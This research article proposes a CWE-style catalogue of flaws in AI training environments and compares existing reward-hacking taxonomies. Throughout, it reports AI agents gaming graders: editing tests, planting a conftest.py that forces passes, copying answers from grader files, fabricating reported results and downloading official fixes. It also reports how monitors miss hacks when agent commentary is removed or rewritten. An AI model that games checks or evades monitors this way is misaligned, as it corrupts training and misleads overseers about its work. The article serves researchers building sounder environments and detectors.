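# Structuring a Catalogue of Training-Environment Flaws: Lessons from the Common Weakness Enumeration

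## Software weaknesses and training-environment flaws: the background

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains it with contributors from industry, universities and government. Each entry has a number, a name and a definition. When someone finds a security hole in a product, an analyst can label it with the number of the underlying mistake, which makes it possible to count thousands of holes by cause.

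AI developers now face a similar classification problem. They train models on tasks inside small software environments, and a flaw in an environment can teach a model the wrong behaviour. During 2026, several research teams published lists of these flaws, each with its own names and categories. CWE has been in use as a shared list for twenty years, and some of its problems are well documented, so it is a natural precedent to study before building a shared list for training environments.

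### Environments, graders and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points for putting a mug in the sink and loses points for breaking it.

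The arrangement is much the same for language models. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking on a page. A grader then scores the attempt, and training uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training environment consists of the task and the tools, files and software the model uses. It also includes the grader, which many researchers call a verifier. The grader may be a test suite, a program that compares answers, or a second model with a marking scheme.

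A grader almost never measures exactly what the designer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, and a high user rating is similarly a proxy for a helpful conversation. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

In a small repair task, the environment might contain a program that gets leap years wrong and a file of tests that a correct program would pass. The model may write to any file in the folder. When it finishes, the grader runs the test file and awards 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The designer expects the model to correct the leap-year rule, but the model can instead change the expected answers in the test file to match what the broken program prints. The grader awards 1 for that as well, and the next training update makes the model slightly more likely to edit tests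 in other tasks.

The mistake in this example is in the environment, whose grader relies on files that the model can change. This kind of mistake is a flaw type, its occurrence in the leap-year task is a flaw instance, and editing the tests is the exploit.

Real cases are often less crude. SWE-bench is a widely cited benchmark in which a model repairs faults reported in real software projects. Its evaluator restores the original test files before grading, so editing them achieves nothing. However, it does not remove new files, and the testing tool PyTest automatically loads any file named conftest.py. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a nine-line conftest.py that changes every reported outcome to a pass, and it passes almost the whole benchmark without repairing anything. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of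 AI agents across 147 environments and found a test runner that took its score from a file the agent could write beforehand.

SWE-bench is used to measure models, but training environments are built in a similar way, and there the consequences of a flaw outlast the test. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the recorded attempts used to train the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its makers had kept each attempt because the submitted code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the submissions beside the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the task description mentions. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a changed order. A review by a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One of them checked for the random seeds used in the test and looked up the answers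 in a table. The 6.9% is a rough estimate, because the reviewers were all models and the twelve software projects were not a random sample, but the audit shows that wrong fixes can pass the tests and enter the training data.

Flaws can also push scores down. Zarov and colleagues warn about the false zero, which is a score of zero that the environment returns because something in it broke. If the training procedure treats that zero as a genuine result, the model learns from it. Such zeros tend to follow particular behaviour, so they bias the learning as well as adding noise. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, report both shortcuts by the agent and environment failures that made the reward independent of the agent's actions. A catalogue of environment flaws therefore has to cover these failures as well as cheating.

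### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and CVE records

CWE depends on a distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to do harm. Unlike a weakness, which is general, a vulnerability belongs to specific versions of a specific product.

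A separate public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record. Only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can publish these records, and many CNAs are software makers reporting on their own products. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in the CVE records and, as *VulReaD* (2026) describes, adds severity scores and other descriptive data. NVD analysts have also added their own CWE labels.

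Cross-site scripting illustrates how the two lists are related. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it first, and its entry is CWE-79, "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation". Suppose that version 3.2 of a forum program displays each member's name exactly as the member typed it. Someone who enters code as a display name can make other members' browsers run that code. The weakness is the failure to neutralise input, the vulnerability is that failure in version 3.2 of this program, and the attack is the choice of a malicious name.

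The forum's maker, or another CNA, publishes a CVE record with an identifier, the affected versions and a description. Somebody must then work out which CWE entry belongs on it, a step that MITRE calls root-cause mapping. The description may not help much. A typical one states who can attack ("unauthenticated attacker") and what the attacker gains ("full admin rights"), and neither phrase identifies the mistake. MITRE's guidance takes the analyst through the search for cross-site scripting:

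- Search the CWE site for "xss". The first result is CWE-79. The second, CWE-725, is a grouping, a set of entries with something in common, and MITRE forbids its use as a label.
- Check the notice under the entry's title, which states whether analysts may use the entry for real vulnerabilities. For CWE-79 they may.
- Check how general the entry is. CWE has four levels of abstraction, and MITRE prefers labels from the two most specific.
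- Look through the related entries for a better fit, and ask a colleague with a different background to verify the choice.

Practice does not always follow the guidance. CVE-2026-65899, published in July 2026, concerns DOMPurify, a library that websites use to clean untrusted page content. In versions from 3.0.0 up to 3.4.9, a function meant to clear the library's settings leaves one security policy in place, so a later user of the same instance inherits it. The vulnerability database GCVE lists this record on its page *CWE-693 Protection Mechanism Failure*, one of the most general entries in the catalogue. About 1,370 vulnerabilities refer to that entry, although its page is marked "Discouraged". A reader can learn from the label that a protection failed, but very little about why.

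Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that a growing majority of CVE records now have a CWE label from the CNA, which knows the product and can examine it. He also said that newcomers find it hard to tell a vulnerability from its underlying weakness, and sometimes choose a label based on the damage done.

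### From rough groupings to 956 weaknesses

CWE grew out of CVE. According to MITRE's *History*, the team that launched the CVE list in 1999 made some preliminary internal groupings of vulnerabilities, attacks and faults. These worked well enough for CVE but were too rough for companies that sold code-scanning tools and needed to state exactly what a tool could find. In 2005 MITRE began a finer classification, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (PLOVER), under a programme sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. PLOVER sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into about 290 types, which the compilers derived from the cases themselves.

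Inconsistent terminology was part of the problem they were trying to fix. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, an anniversary report from September 2026, recalls that similar problems had different names, familiar terms had several meanings, and some descriptions concerned the method of attack or its consequence instead of the underlying condition. The current literature on reward hacking has similar problems.

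The first public draft of CWE appeared on 15 March 2006, and its own website followed on 22 September. Version 1.0, in September 2008, introduced separate arrangements of the list for developers and researchers. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026 with a redesigned data format, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The rest are groupings, views (selections made for one audience or purpose) and retired items. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repair security weaknesses, sorted the whole list and found that 102 of the 956 weaknesses concern hardware design.

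The anniversary report separates attack, vulnerability and weakness by the question each one answers. The same questions fit a training environment reasonably well:

| Question | In security | In a training environment |
|---|---|---|
| What does someone do to profit? | Attack | Exploit |
| Where has the problem occurred? | Vulnerability, with a CVE record | Flaw instance |
| What condition made it possible? | Weakness, with a CWE entry | Flaw type |

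The right-hand column is an inference and does not come from MITRE. The analogy is imperfect in two places. First, a false zero does harm without being exploited, whereas a vulnerability by definition needs someone able to exploit it. Second, no public institution supports the middle row on the training side. CWE was able to build on CVE's records and still receives a steady supply of cases from them, but environment builders have no common register of flaw instances.

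### Who would use a catalogue of environment flaws

Builders would probably be the first to consult the catalogue. Epoch AI reports that stopping models from gaming graders takes extensive iteration on both environments and tasks, and that builders find it hard to produce more environments without losing quality. Before training starts, a builder wants to know what usually goes wrong, how to test for it and which repair will last. *Avalon-M1* describes a repair that did not last. Some coding environments contained the project's full version history, including the official fix. The team removed everything later than the task, but in one subsequent audit the model downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. A catalogue entry about version history would have described only the first route, while an entry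 about solutions within the model's reach would have covered both but been vaguer about what to do.

Some builders would also want to use the catalogue as a source of tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a grader with deliberately awkward answers before spending money on training. It gives ordinary examples of flaws, such as a grader that accepts the first number in a response or one that treats printed text as proof that a program works.

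A reviewer, by contrast, examines somebody else's tasks and decides what to do with each. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, Rajan reports that engineers repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in 404 hours. They sorted the defects into six categories. Reviewers doing this work need definitions that two people would apply in the same way and a record of the evidence for each decision. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of graders that check written answers, acknowledges that deciding what a grader should accept is a matter of judgement, and publishes its decisions so that others can contest them.

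Researchers who follow trends want counts they can compare between years and organisations. Software security has such counts, though they are imperfect. The Top 25 list draws on 39,080 CVE records from a single year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and 41.5% of them stem from weaknesses that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019, as Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports. CISA uses this figure to argue that software makers should remove whole classes of weakness instead of patching vulnerabilities one at a time. That argument depends on the vulnerabilities being labelled with the correct weaknesses.

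Counts of environment flaws would need an accompanying measure of harm, because the most frequent flaws may not be the most harmful. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) took verified web environments and reintroduced defects one kind at a time. Errors of meaning had been the most frequent kind in the raw environments, but many of them did only modest damage to learning. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible completion conditions caused the largest drops in success.

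### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public catalogue like the CWE for training environments. Some shorter lists exist, most of them by-products of audits.

The closest thing to a catalogue of training-environment flaws is an appendix to *Avalon-M1*. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during their training run and sorted the problems by mechanism into thirteen kinds, each with a typical symptom, a fix and a count. The most common problem, found in 60 environments, was that feedback, metadata or error messages leaked the reference answer. The list comes from real training environments and covers broken tasks and lost sessions as well as reward hacks, but it is one team's summary and describes each kind in about a line.

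Wang and colleagues offer more explanation and make a broader claim. They reviewed known incidents, derived eight classes of flaw and a checklist of 30 questions, and found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Because they focus on benchmarks, they pay little attention to problems that matter mainly in training, such as the false zero.

Other works do part of what such a catalogue would do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies and classifies the errors that graders make and their effects on training. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides 331 hackable environments with 3,632 recorded exploits, which is closer to a collection of cases than to a catalogue of causes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, so its categories are based on what the model does. CWE combines permanent identifiers, a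 full definition for every entry, rules for choosing between entries and a public supply of labelled cases, and none of these works appears to have all four.

### Two design questions

Merging these lists would require deciding how specific an entry should be. "Reference leakage" in *Avalon-M1* covers hidden test names in a failure message, answers in a tool's metadata and answers in an exception, which a programmer would fix in three different places. Splitting it into three entries would give programmers better instructions, but it would lose the large, memorable count of a single entry, lengthen the catalogue and leave reviewers with more near-identical entries to choose from.

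The other decision is how to handle a flaw that fits several entries. Wang and colleagues, for example, give two correct explanations of the SWE-bench exploit with the nine-line file. In one place they attribute it to a violated trust boundary, because the evaluator relies on test results that the agent can alter. In another they attribute it to poor isolation, because the agent's files and the tests share a container. Their taxonomy has a separate class for each explanation.

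Published counts already depend on how their compilers handled items that fit more than one category. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* counts each task once, under the main change the engineers made to it. *Avalon-M1* lets its categories overlap. Its counts, excluding one row that has a different basis, add up to 286 for 114 repositories, or about two and a half rows per repository. Some of that surplus comes from repositories with several unrelated flaws, and some may come from single flaws that belong in more than one row, but readers cannot separate the two using the published totals.

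## What an entry should describe: the flaw, the exploit or the result

A label for a reward hack could name the mistake in the environment, how the model exploited it, or the resulting undeserved score. A catalogue's compilers must choose between these before deciding how specific an entry should be. CWE names the mistake, while most published lists of reward hacks name the model's behaviour.

### CWE's rule

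In root-cause mapping, the label should identify the underlying mistake, even when the CVE description focuses on the attack. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* separates the weakness from other parts of a description. A phrase like "improper bounds check" identifies the weakness, while "gain privileges" is a technical impact and "unauthenticated remote attacker" is a prerequisite, a condition for the attack to work.

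MITRE illustrates the difference with a one-sentence description of a vulnerability in an invented product, MyProduct. Versions 10.1 to 10.6 have an insecure direct object reference that lets an unauthenticated attacker read sensitive data and run certain commands with full admin rights through one parameter of a web interface. The weakness is the insecure direct object reference, which means the program fetches whatever a user-supplied identifier points to without checking whether that user is entitled to it. The prerequisite is that the attacker need not log in, and the technical impact is the access to data and commands. The version numbers and the parameter only locate the vulnerability, so they don't affect the label.

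The prerequisite is easy to mistake for the cause, because "unauthenticated" resembles the names of real weaknesses such as missing authentication. A developer who made that mistake might add a login page to MyProduct. Strangers could no longer reach the parameter, but any customer with an account could still fetch other customers' records. The impact is also a poor guide, because many unrelated mistakes can give an attacker admin rights, and each needs its own repair.

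MITRE justifies the rule by saying that causes show a software maker where to invest. Labellers do not always follow the rule, as a later section describes.

### Schemes that classify what the model did

*Terminal Wrench*, which appeared in April 2026, labels the agent's strategy. Bercovich and colleagues took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for terminal agents, which are models that work through a computer's command line. They added an instruction to look for ways of passing the grader without doing the task, and ran more than 40,000 trials. A language model judged each trajectory (the full record of an attempt) as a serious exploit, a minor hack, a legitimate solution or an attempt that earned no reward. The team then ran a more intensive search on 395 promising tasks and confirmed 331 of them as hackable, using automated classification and manual spot-checks. Each of the 3,632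 successful hacks has one or more of eleven strategy labels:

| Label | Trajectories | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with code that has no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Meets the wording of the task but defeats its purpose |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the grader's source code or an answer key |
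| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or alters system tools or libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared state through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy an automatic inspection |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting compliance |
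| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate |

The counts add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 labels per trajectory. Bercovich and colleagues explain how the judge sorted the outcomes but not how they assigned the strategy labels, and they report no test of agreement, so small differences between the counts mean little.

The most common label, which covers 62% of the hacks, is a bigger problem for a builder because it does not identify the mistake in the environment. Code with no real logic may pass because there are too few tests, because the agent can see the expected answers, or because the grader checks only that a file exists. Somebody would have to examine each environment to find out which.

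The number of exploits does not reliably indicate the number of flawed environments either. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same 3,632 trajectories from 1,860 tasks as *Terminal Wrench*, but attributes them to 409 environments instead of 331. *Terminal Wrench* probably has the lower count because it applies a stricter standard of confirmation.

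Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also classifies behaviour, but uses fixed rules where *Terminal Wrench* used a judge. Agents work through multi-step jobs such as log analysis, in a set-up that contains the kinds of shortcut found in ordinary evaluations. The system logs every command and file access, and the rules assign any of six labels to the log:

- **Leakage:** the agent takes the answer, or a decisive part of it, from information that lies near the task but does not belong to it.
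- **Tampering:** the agent changes the code or state that measures its work.
- **Sequence manipulation:** the agent skips required steps, for example by inventing the files that those steps should have produced.
- **Proxy gaming:** the agent exploits the way the grader reads its output, or improves a stand-in measure such as a running time that it reports itself.
- **Special-casing:** the agent fits its work to the checks that it can see or guess, and fails the general task.
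- **Denial of evaluation:** the agent tries to escape a bad score by disrupting the grading.

When a run triggers several labels, a fixed order of precedence determines the main one. Sequence manipulation accounted for 31% of the exploits and leakage for 24%.

Thaman validated the rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs, and agreed with 47 of the 50 flags. In the other three flagged runs, the agent had listed a directory but did not use what it found. None of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit, but that result is still compatible with the rules missing exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, and eight of the thirteen models had measured exploit rates below that. The audit also tested only whether a run contained an exploit. It gives no separate figure for how often the rules chose the right label out of the six, which a catalogue would need.

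*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme of this type, TRACE, built to test how well models detect hacks. It sorts 54 types of exploit into ten groups under four targets: the test suite, the quality of the solution's code, the sources of information and the running system. A coding model wrote conversations to fit the types, and three software engineers reviewed them, leaving 268 hacked and 249 honest conversations. About 39% of the instances had several types. The engineers agreed closely on the type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Real transcripts would probably be harder to label, since nobody writes them to match a definition.

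TRACE describes behaviours in enough detail to compare them with repairs, and its types do not correspond well to the repairs needed. Six of the types are ways of interfering with tests, such as deleting a failing test, weakening a check or extending a time limit. A builder can prevent most of these at once by keeping the tests where the agent cannot modify them. Hard-coding outputs is a single type, but it has several possible causes. The agent may have been able to read the answers, or the grader may use the same few inputs every time, and hiding the answer file does not fix the second problem.

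Some behaviours can be recognised as exploits only if you know how the grader works. TRACE includes filling a program with comments, which is a reward hack if the grader rewards comments and otherwise just bad style. Deshpande and colleagues found that models searching for hacks tended to dismiss badly built solutions as poor engineering, even after the team gave them a more explicit prompt.

### Schemes that classify the place or the mistake

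A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sorts hacks by the place that the model exploits. It has four levels, which the survey presents as an escalation that accompanies growing capability:

- At the feature level, the model exaggerates surface traits that raise the score, such as length or flattery.
- At the representation level, it skips the real work and produces something that the grader cannot distinguish from it, such as invented reasoning that leads to a correct answer.
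- At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of a judging model.
- At the environment level, it interferes with the tools, logs, tests or observations on which the evaluation depends.

A builder can use the level to work out roughly where to look, but it is too broad to identify the repair, because the environment level includes both rewritten tests and tricks that exploit the camera angle.

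*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to classifying flaws, because it divides reward hacks into two overlapping categories by what the designer got wrong. If the reward itself is flawed, the designer generally has to change what earns it. If the reward is reasonable but the environment is under-constrained, the designer usually has to fix a bug or enforce an unwritten rule. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints specify a task together.

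In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a reward flaw, but they point out that the agent might never have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon. The designer could have rewarded finishing or stopped the targets from reappearing.

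The survey and *AI Finds A Way* appear to disagree about another case. A robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the human judges believed it had grasped the object. Their judgement was the reward, and Dharna and colleagues treat the case as a flawed reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues list camera-angle hacks at the environment level. Both choices are defensible, but a builder could not learn from either label that the judges were unable to perceive depth. The experimenters solved the problem by adding visual cues to the scene and keeping the human judges.

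Two other works name mistakes more directly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17 widely used benchmarks to create the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Apart from those on reporting, its checks fall under two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

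Each failed check corresponds to a named flaw, such as data left over from an earlier task, correct answers that the agent can access, or tests that miss edge cases. When the team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) uses a shorter list of flaws to screen environments before training. A language model checks whether the instructions, the grader and the supplied files are consistent with one another, and it can do this without seeing an exploit. Its labels include "verifier too weak", "answer leak", "ambiguous instruction" and a mismatch between the instructions and what the environment provides. In TMax, the cleanest of three pools, the model passed 35.8% of the environments and flagged 40.4% for a weak verifier. These figures are rough because the screening passes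 some flawed environments and flags some sound ones.

### One incident under seven schemes

In one of Thaman's examples, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte service log for identifiers that meet certain conditions and write them to a file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found the grader's internal index in a directory that the task description did not mention, and copied the identifiers from it. The output was correct and passed, but the monitoring rules recorded an exploit. In a hardened version of the environment, Thaman made the directory inaccessible to the agent, and the same agent then solved the task honestly.

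The first label below is Thaman's own. The others are inferences from the published definitions.

| Scheme | Label that fits the incident | What a builder learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Leakage | The agent found the answer outside the task |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Structural extraction | The agent read grader code or an answer key |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Information leakage, probably "metadata mining" | The agent used information from around the task |
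| Wang, Tian and colleagues | Environment level, or arguably representation level | The problem is in the surroundings, or in the shortcut itself |
| Dharna and colleagues | Under-constrained environment | The reward can stay, but something needs restricting |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent not isolated from the correct answers | Put the answers out of the agent's reach |
| *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* | Answer leak | Something supplied with the task contains the answer |

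The checklist gives the most useful label because it nearly describes the repair that worked. The behaviour labels are also fairly useful, since reading an answer file leaves little doubt about what went wrong.

They do worse on another of Thaman's examples, in which the agent has to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed, but never loaded the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Thaman's main label is sequence manipulation, because the agent skipped the steps before the report. A builder who took that label as a diagnosis might enforce the order of the steps, and the agent could then fabricate the output of each one. The flaw is that the checker accepts reported results without recomputing them.

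### What exploit labels are good for

Exploit labels are practical because a reviewer can assign them from a transcript before anyone knows what is wrong with the environment. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts a run as an exploit attempt only if the agent acts and the commands themselves show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support the finding, but reviewers do not require it, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal. Attempts that the environment blocked also count. A catalogue organised purely by flaw would have no place for blocked attempts, although a developer would want to know about them.

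Detection also depends on behaviour, because a monitor that watches a model at work has access to its actions but not to the grader's source code. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets of reward hacking under six categories of behaviour and tested six language models as detectors. One of the best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, classified 93% of all cases correctly. It reached 99% on reward tampering, where the agent changes the code that computes its reward, but only 72% on exploits that interfere with the surrounding system. The 72% figure is imprecise because it rests on at most 43 examples, but the overall score alone would not have revealed this weakness.

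Bercovich and colleagues used their labels in a similar way. They tested a monitor on the original trajectories and on versions without the agent's commentary. When set to falsely flag 5% of honest runs, the monitor caught 82% of the original hacks and 44% of those without commentary. In a third version, they kept the commentary but rewrote it to remove any mention of hacking. Detection then fell most for algorithmic simplification and constraint loopholes, which look the most like ordinary work. A developer who relies on monitoring can use this result to see which exploits a monitor is likely to miss.

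However, a scheme built for detection may discard information a builder needs. One of the datasets in *RH-Detect* has a label for cases in which the testing system leaks the answer, which is a flaw. Quan and colleagues convert this label to "answer-key extraction", which is a behaviour, and use the same heading for cases in which the agent discovered a secret in the environment. Their common format has fields for how the behaviour arose, how someone verified it and which model produced it, but none for the flaw. That is reasonable in a test of detectors, but a builder who wanted to repair the environments would have to go back to the original data.

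A later analyst also cannot infer the flaw from the behaviour alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes the same point about an older classification, which divides failures of a measure under pressure into four kinds by mechanism. It treats a symptom as a reason to test for one of the mechanisms and requires direct evidence before assigning it.

### Flaws that no exploit reveals

Graders can also reject correct work, in which case there is no exploit to label. Zhu and colleagues found this in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Its graders looked for particular elements on live websites, and when the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. A reviewer searching the agent's transcripts for suspicious behaviour would have found none. In training,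 each of these failures would give correct work a reward of zero.

An agent can also pass a task undeservedly without using an exploit. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader counts them as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes such results from cheating, describing them as unearned passes that an underpowered grader is enough to explain.

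Finding these flaws requires inspecting the environment itself. The checklist recommends using an automatic solver known to be correct to show whether each task can be completed, and looking for odd results such as repeated failures on easy tasks. Reviewers can also find flaws by reading through the environment, though this is laborious. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, reviewers went through the pages, databases and workflows of 80 raw web environments and labelled 1,286 defects, about 16 per environment.

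Patching a grader to stop exploits can introduce another flaw. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) warns that overly restrictive patches silently block legitimate solutions. Its procedure therefore includes an agent that tries to solve the task properly, alongside one that attacks the grader and one that repairs it. Counting only exploits would miss this flaw, because a patch that rejected every answer would also stop every exploit.

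### Where the comparison with software breaks down

What counts as a weakness in software depends on a security policy. The definition of a vulnerability MITRE uses covers violations of an "explicit or implicit" policy, so security analysts also work with unwritten standards. Most of those standards are widely shared, though. Hardly anyone would argue, for example, that a stranger should be able to run commands on a company's server.

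Whether something is a flaw in a training environment depends on the intended task, which differs between environments and which the designer may never have written down in full. TRACE lists searching the web for a solution as a type of exploit, whereas *OWE-Bench* explicitly allows agents to reuse public methods and code, so the same search could be cheating in one environment and good practice in another. Constraint loopholes, which account for 849 trajectories in *Terminal Wrench*, always raise this difficulty because a labeller has to decide what the task's author wanted, not only what the author wrote. *OWE-Bench* avoids forcing that decision by recording ambiguous cases separately from exploit attempts, and its released audit data list eleven borderline cases that it did not count.

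A grader that works as intended can still become a flaw when a builder adopts it for a stricter task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested existing open-source validators against task rules that were stricter than the validators' own, and some of the validators accepted answers that the task ruled out. Those validators may still suit their original purpose. A CWE entry can describe missing authentication as a problem for any function that needs protecting, but an entry on lenient validation has to refer to a particular task.

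The attacker is also different. In the MyProduct example, the prerequisite separates outsiders from people with an account. In a training environment, the same model does both the honest work and the cheating, with the same permissions. The prerequisites in an entry should therefore state what access the exploit requires, such as reading a certain directory or writing to the test folder. This often suggests a repair, because a builder can remove any access that the honest solution does not need.

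### A record with separate fields

It seems sensible to follow CWE in naming the catalogue's entries after flaws, since builders need them for repairs and some flaws have no exploit. The record of each flaw instance can still keep the other information, provided that each kind has its own field. Two of the cases above would look like this:

| Field | Log-search task | Chrome tasks in OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
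| Intended task | Find the identifiers by searching the log | Complete the task on a working website |
| Flaw | The agent can read the grader's answer index | The grader depends on page elements that the website's owner can change |
| Exploit | Copies the answers; needs read access to the index | None |
| Result | Full credit without the search | Correct work fails; success rate 28 points too low for one agent |
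| Repair | Remove the index from the agent's reach; tested | Grade against a fixed copy of the website; proposed |

This format is a proposal based on the evidence above, and no published scheme appears to use exactly these fields. Reviewers need the first field to judge the second. If the designer never stated the intended task, the reviewer should write down the interpretation they used so others can dispute it.

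The record also needs to distinguish "none" from "unknown". A reviewer who finds a hollow implementation in a transcript can fill in the exploit and the result, and mark the flaw as unknown until someone examines the grader. A blocked attempt would have an entry in the exploit field and "none" as the result. In the OSWorld case, "none" in the exploit field rules out cheating as the cause of the wrong scores. A published count of flaws should state how many records still have an unknown flaw, or it will overrepresent the mistakes that are easiest to diagnose.

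The repair field should list what the repair was tested against, since stopping one exploit does not prove that the flaw is gone. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* found several different exploits for the same tasks, and blocking one could leave others open. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward by repeatedly damaging shields that grew back. After the designers patched that exploit, the agents broke the simulator itself. Testing a repair therefore requires at least a new search for exploits and a run with solutions known to be correct.

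## How specific an entry should be: CWE's four levels

A reviewer could fill in the flaw field of such a record as broadly as "the grader accepts bad work" or as narrowly as the name of one mistake in one testing tool, and both could be true of the same environment. The same choice arises for every weakness in CWE, so each one is assigned a level of abstraction, and CWE specifies which levels labellers should use.

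### Levels and dimensions

The more dimensions of a weakness a CWE description specifies, the fewer cases it covers. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses five dimensions: behaviour, resource, property, programming language and technology. A behaviour is an action, usually one that the product takes. A resource is what the action works on, such as memory or a file. A property is a security-relevant characteristic of a behaviour or resource, such as whether the program can trust a piece of input.

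| Level | Dimensions it typically fixes | Example from the glossary | What the example fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | No number given; nothing more abstract exists | CWE-682, Incorrect Calculation | A mistake, but not where it occurs or what it affects |
| Class | One or two of behaviour, property and resource | CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption | Consumption, and the fact that it is uncontrolled, for any resource |
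| Base | Two or three of the five | CWE-134, Use of Externally-Controlled Format String | Use (behaviour), format string (resource), externally controlled (property) |
| Variant | Three to five of the five | CWE-467, Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type | Applying a function (behaviour), pointer (resource), languages that have pointers |

A format string is a template that tells a program how to print data, and an attacker who can supply the template may be able to read or change the program's memory. The sizeof() mistake is narrower. The programmer wants the size of some data but gets the size of the pointer, which holds only the data's address.

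The ranges overlap, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine an entry's level. In the glossary's analysis, CWE-134 and CWE-467 both fix three dimensions, but CWE-134 is a base and CWE-467 is a variant because it depends on a particular kind of programming language.

MITRE's documents also differ slightly in how they define the levels. The *CWE Mapping Guidance*, last updated in 2021, gives a class two dimensions, while the glossary allows one. The *Schema Documentation* (2026) describes a base as "mostly independent of a resource or technology". That is an odd description of CWE-134, because a format string is a specific resource. The levels began as working labels. In *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*, Christey (2008) acknowledged that the CWE team had never formally defined them and that some entries were inconsistent as a result. One was CWE-687, a function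 call with an incorrectly specified argument value, which the team had labelled a variant although nothing ties it to a language or a technology.

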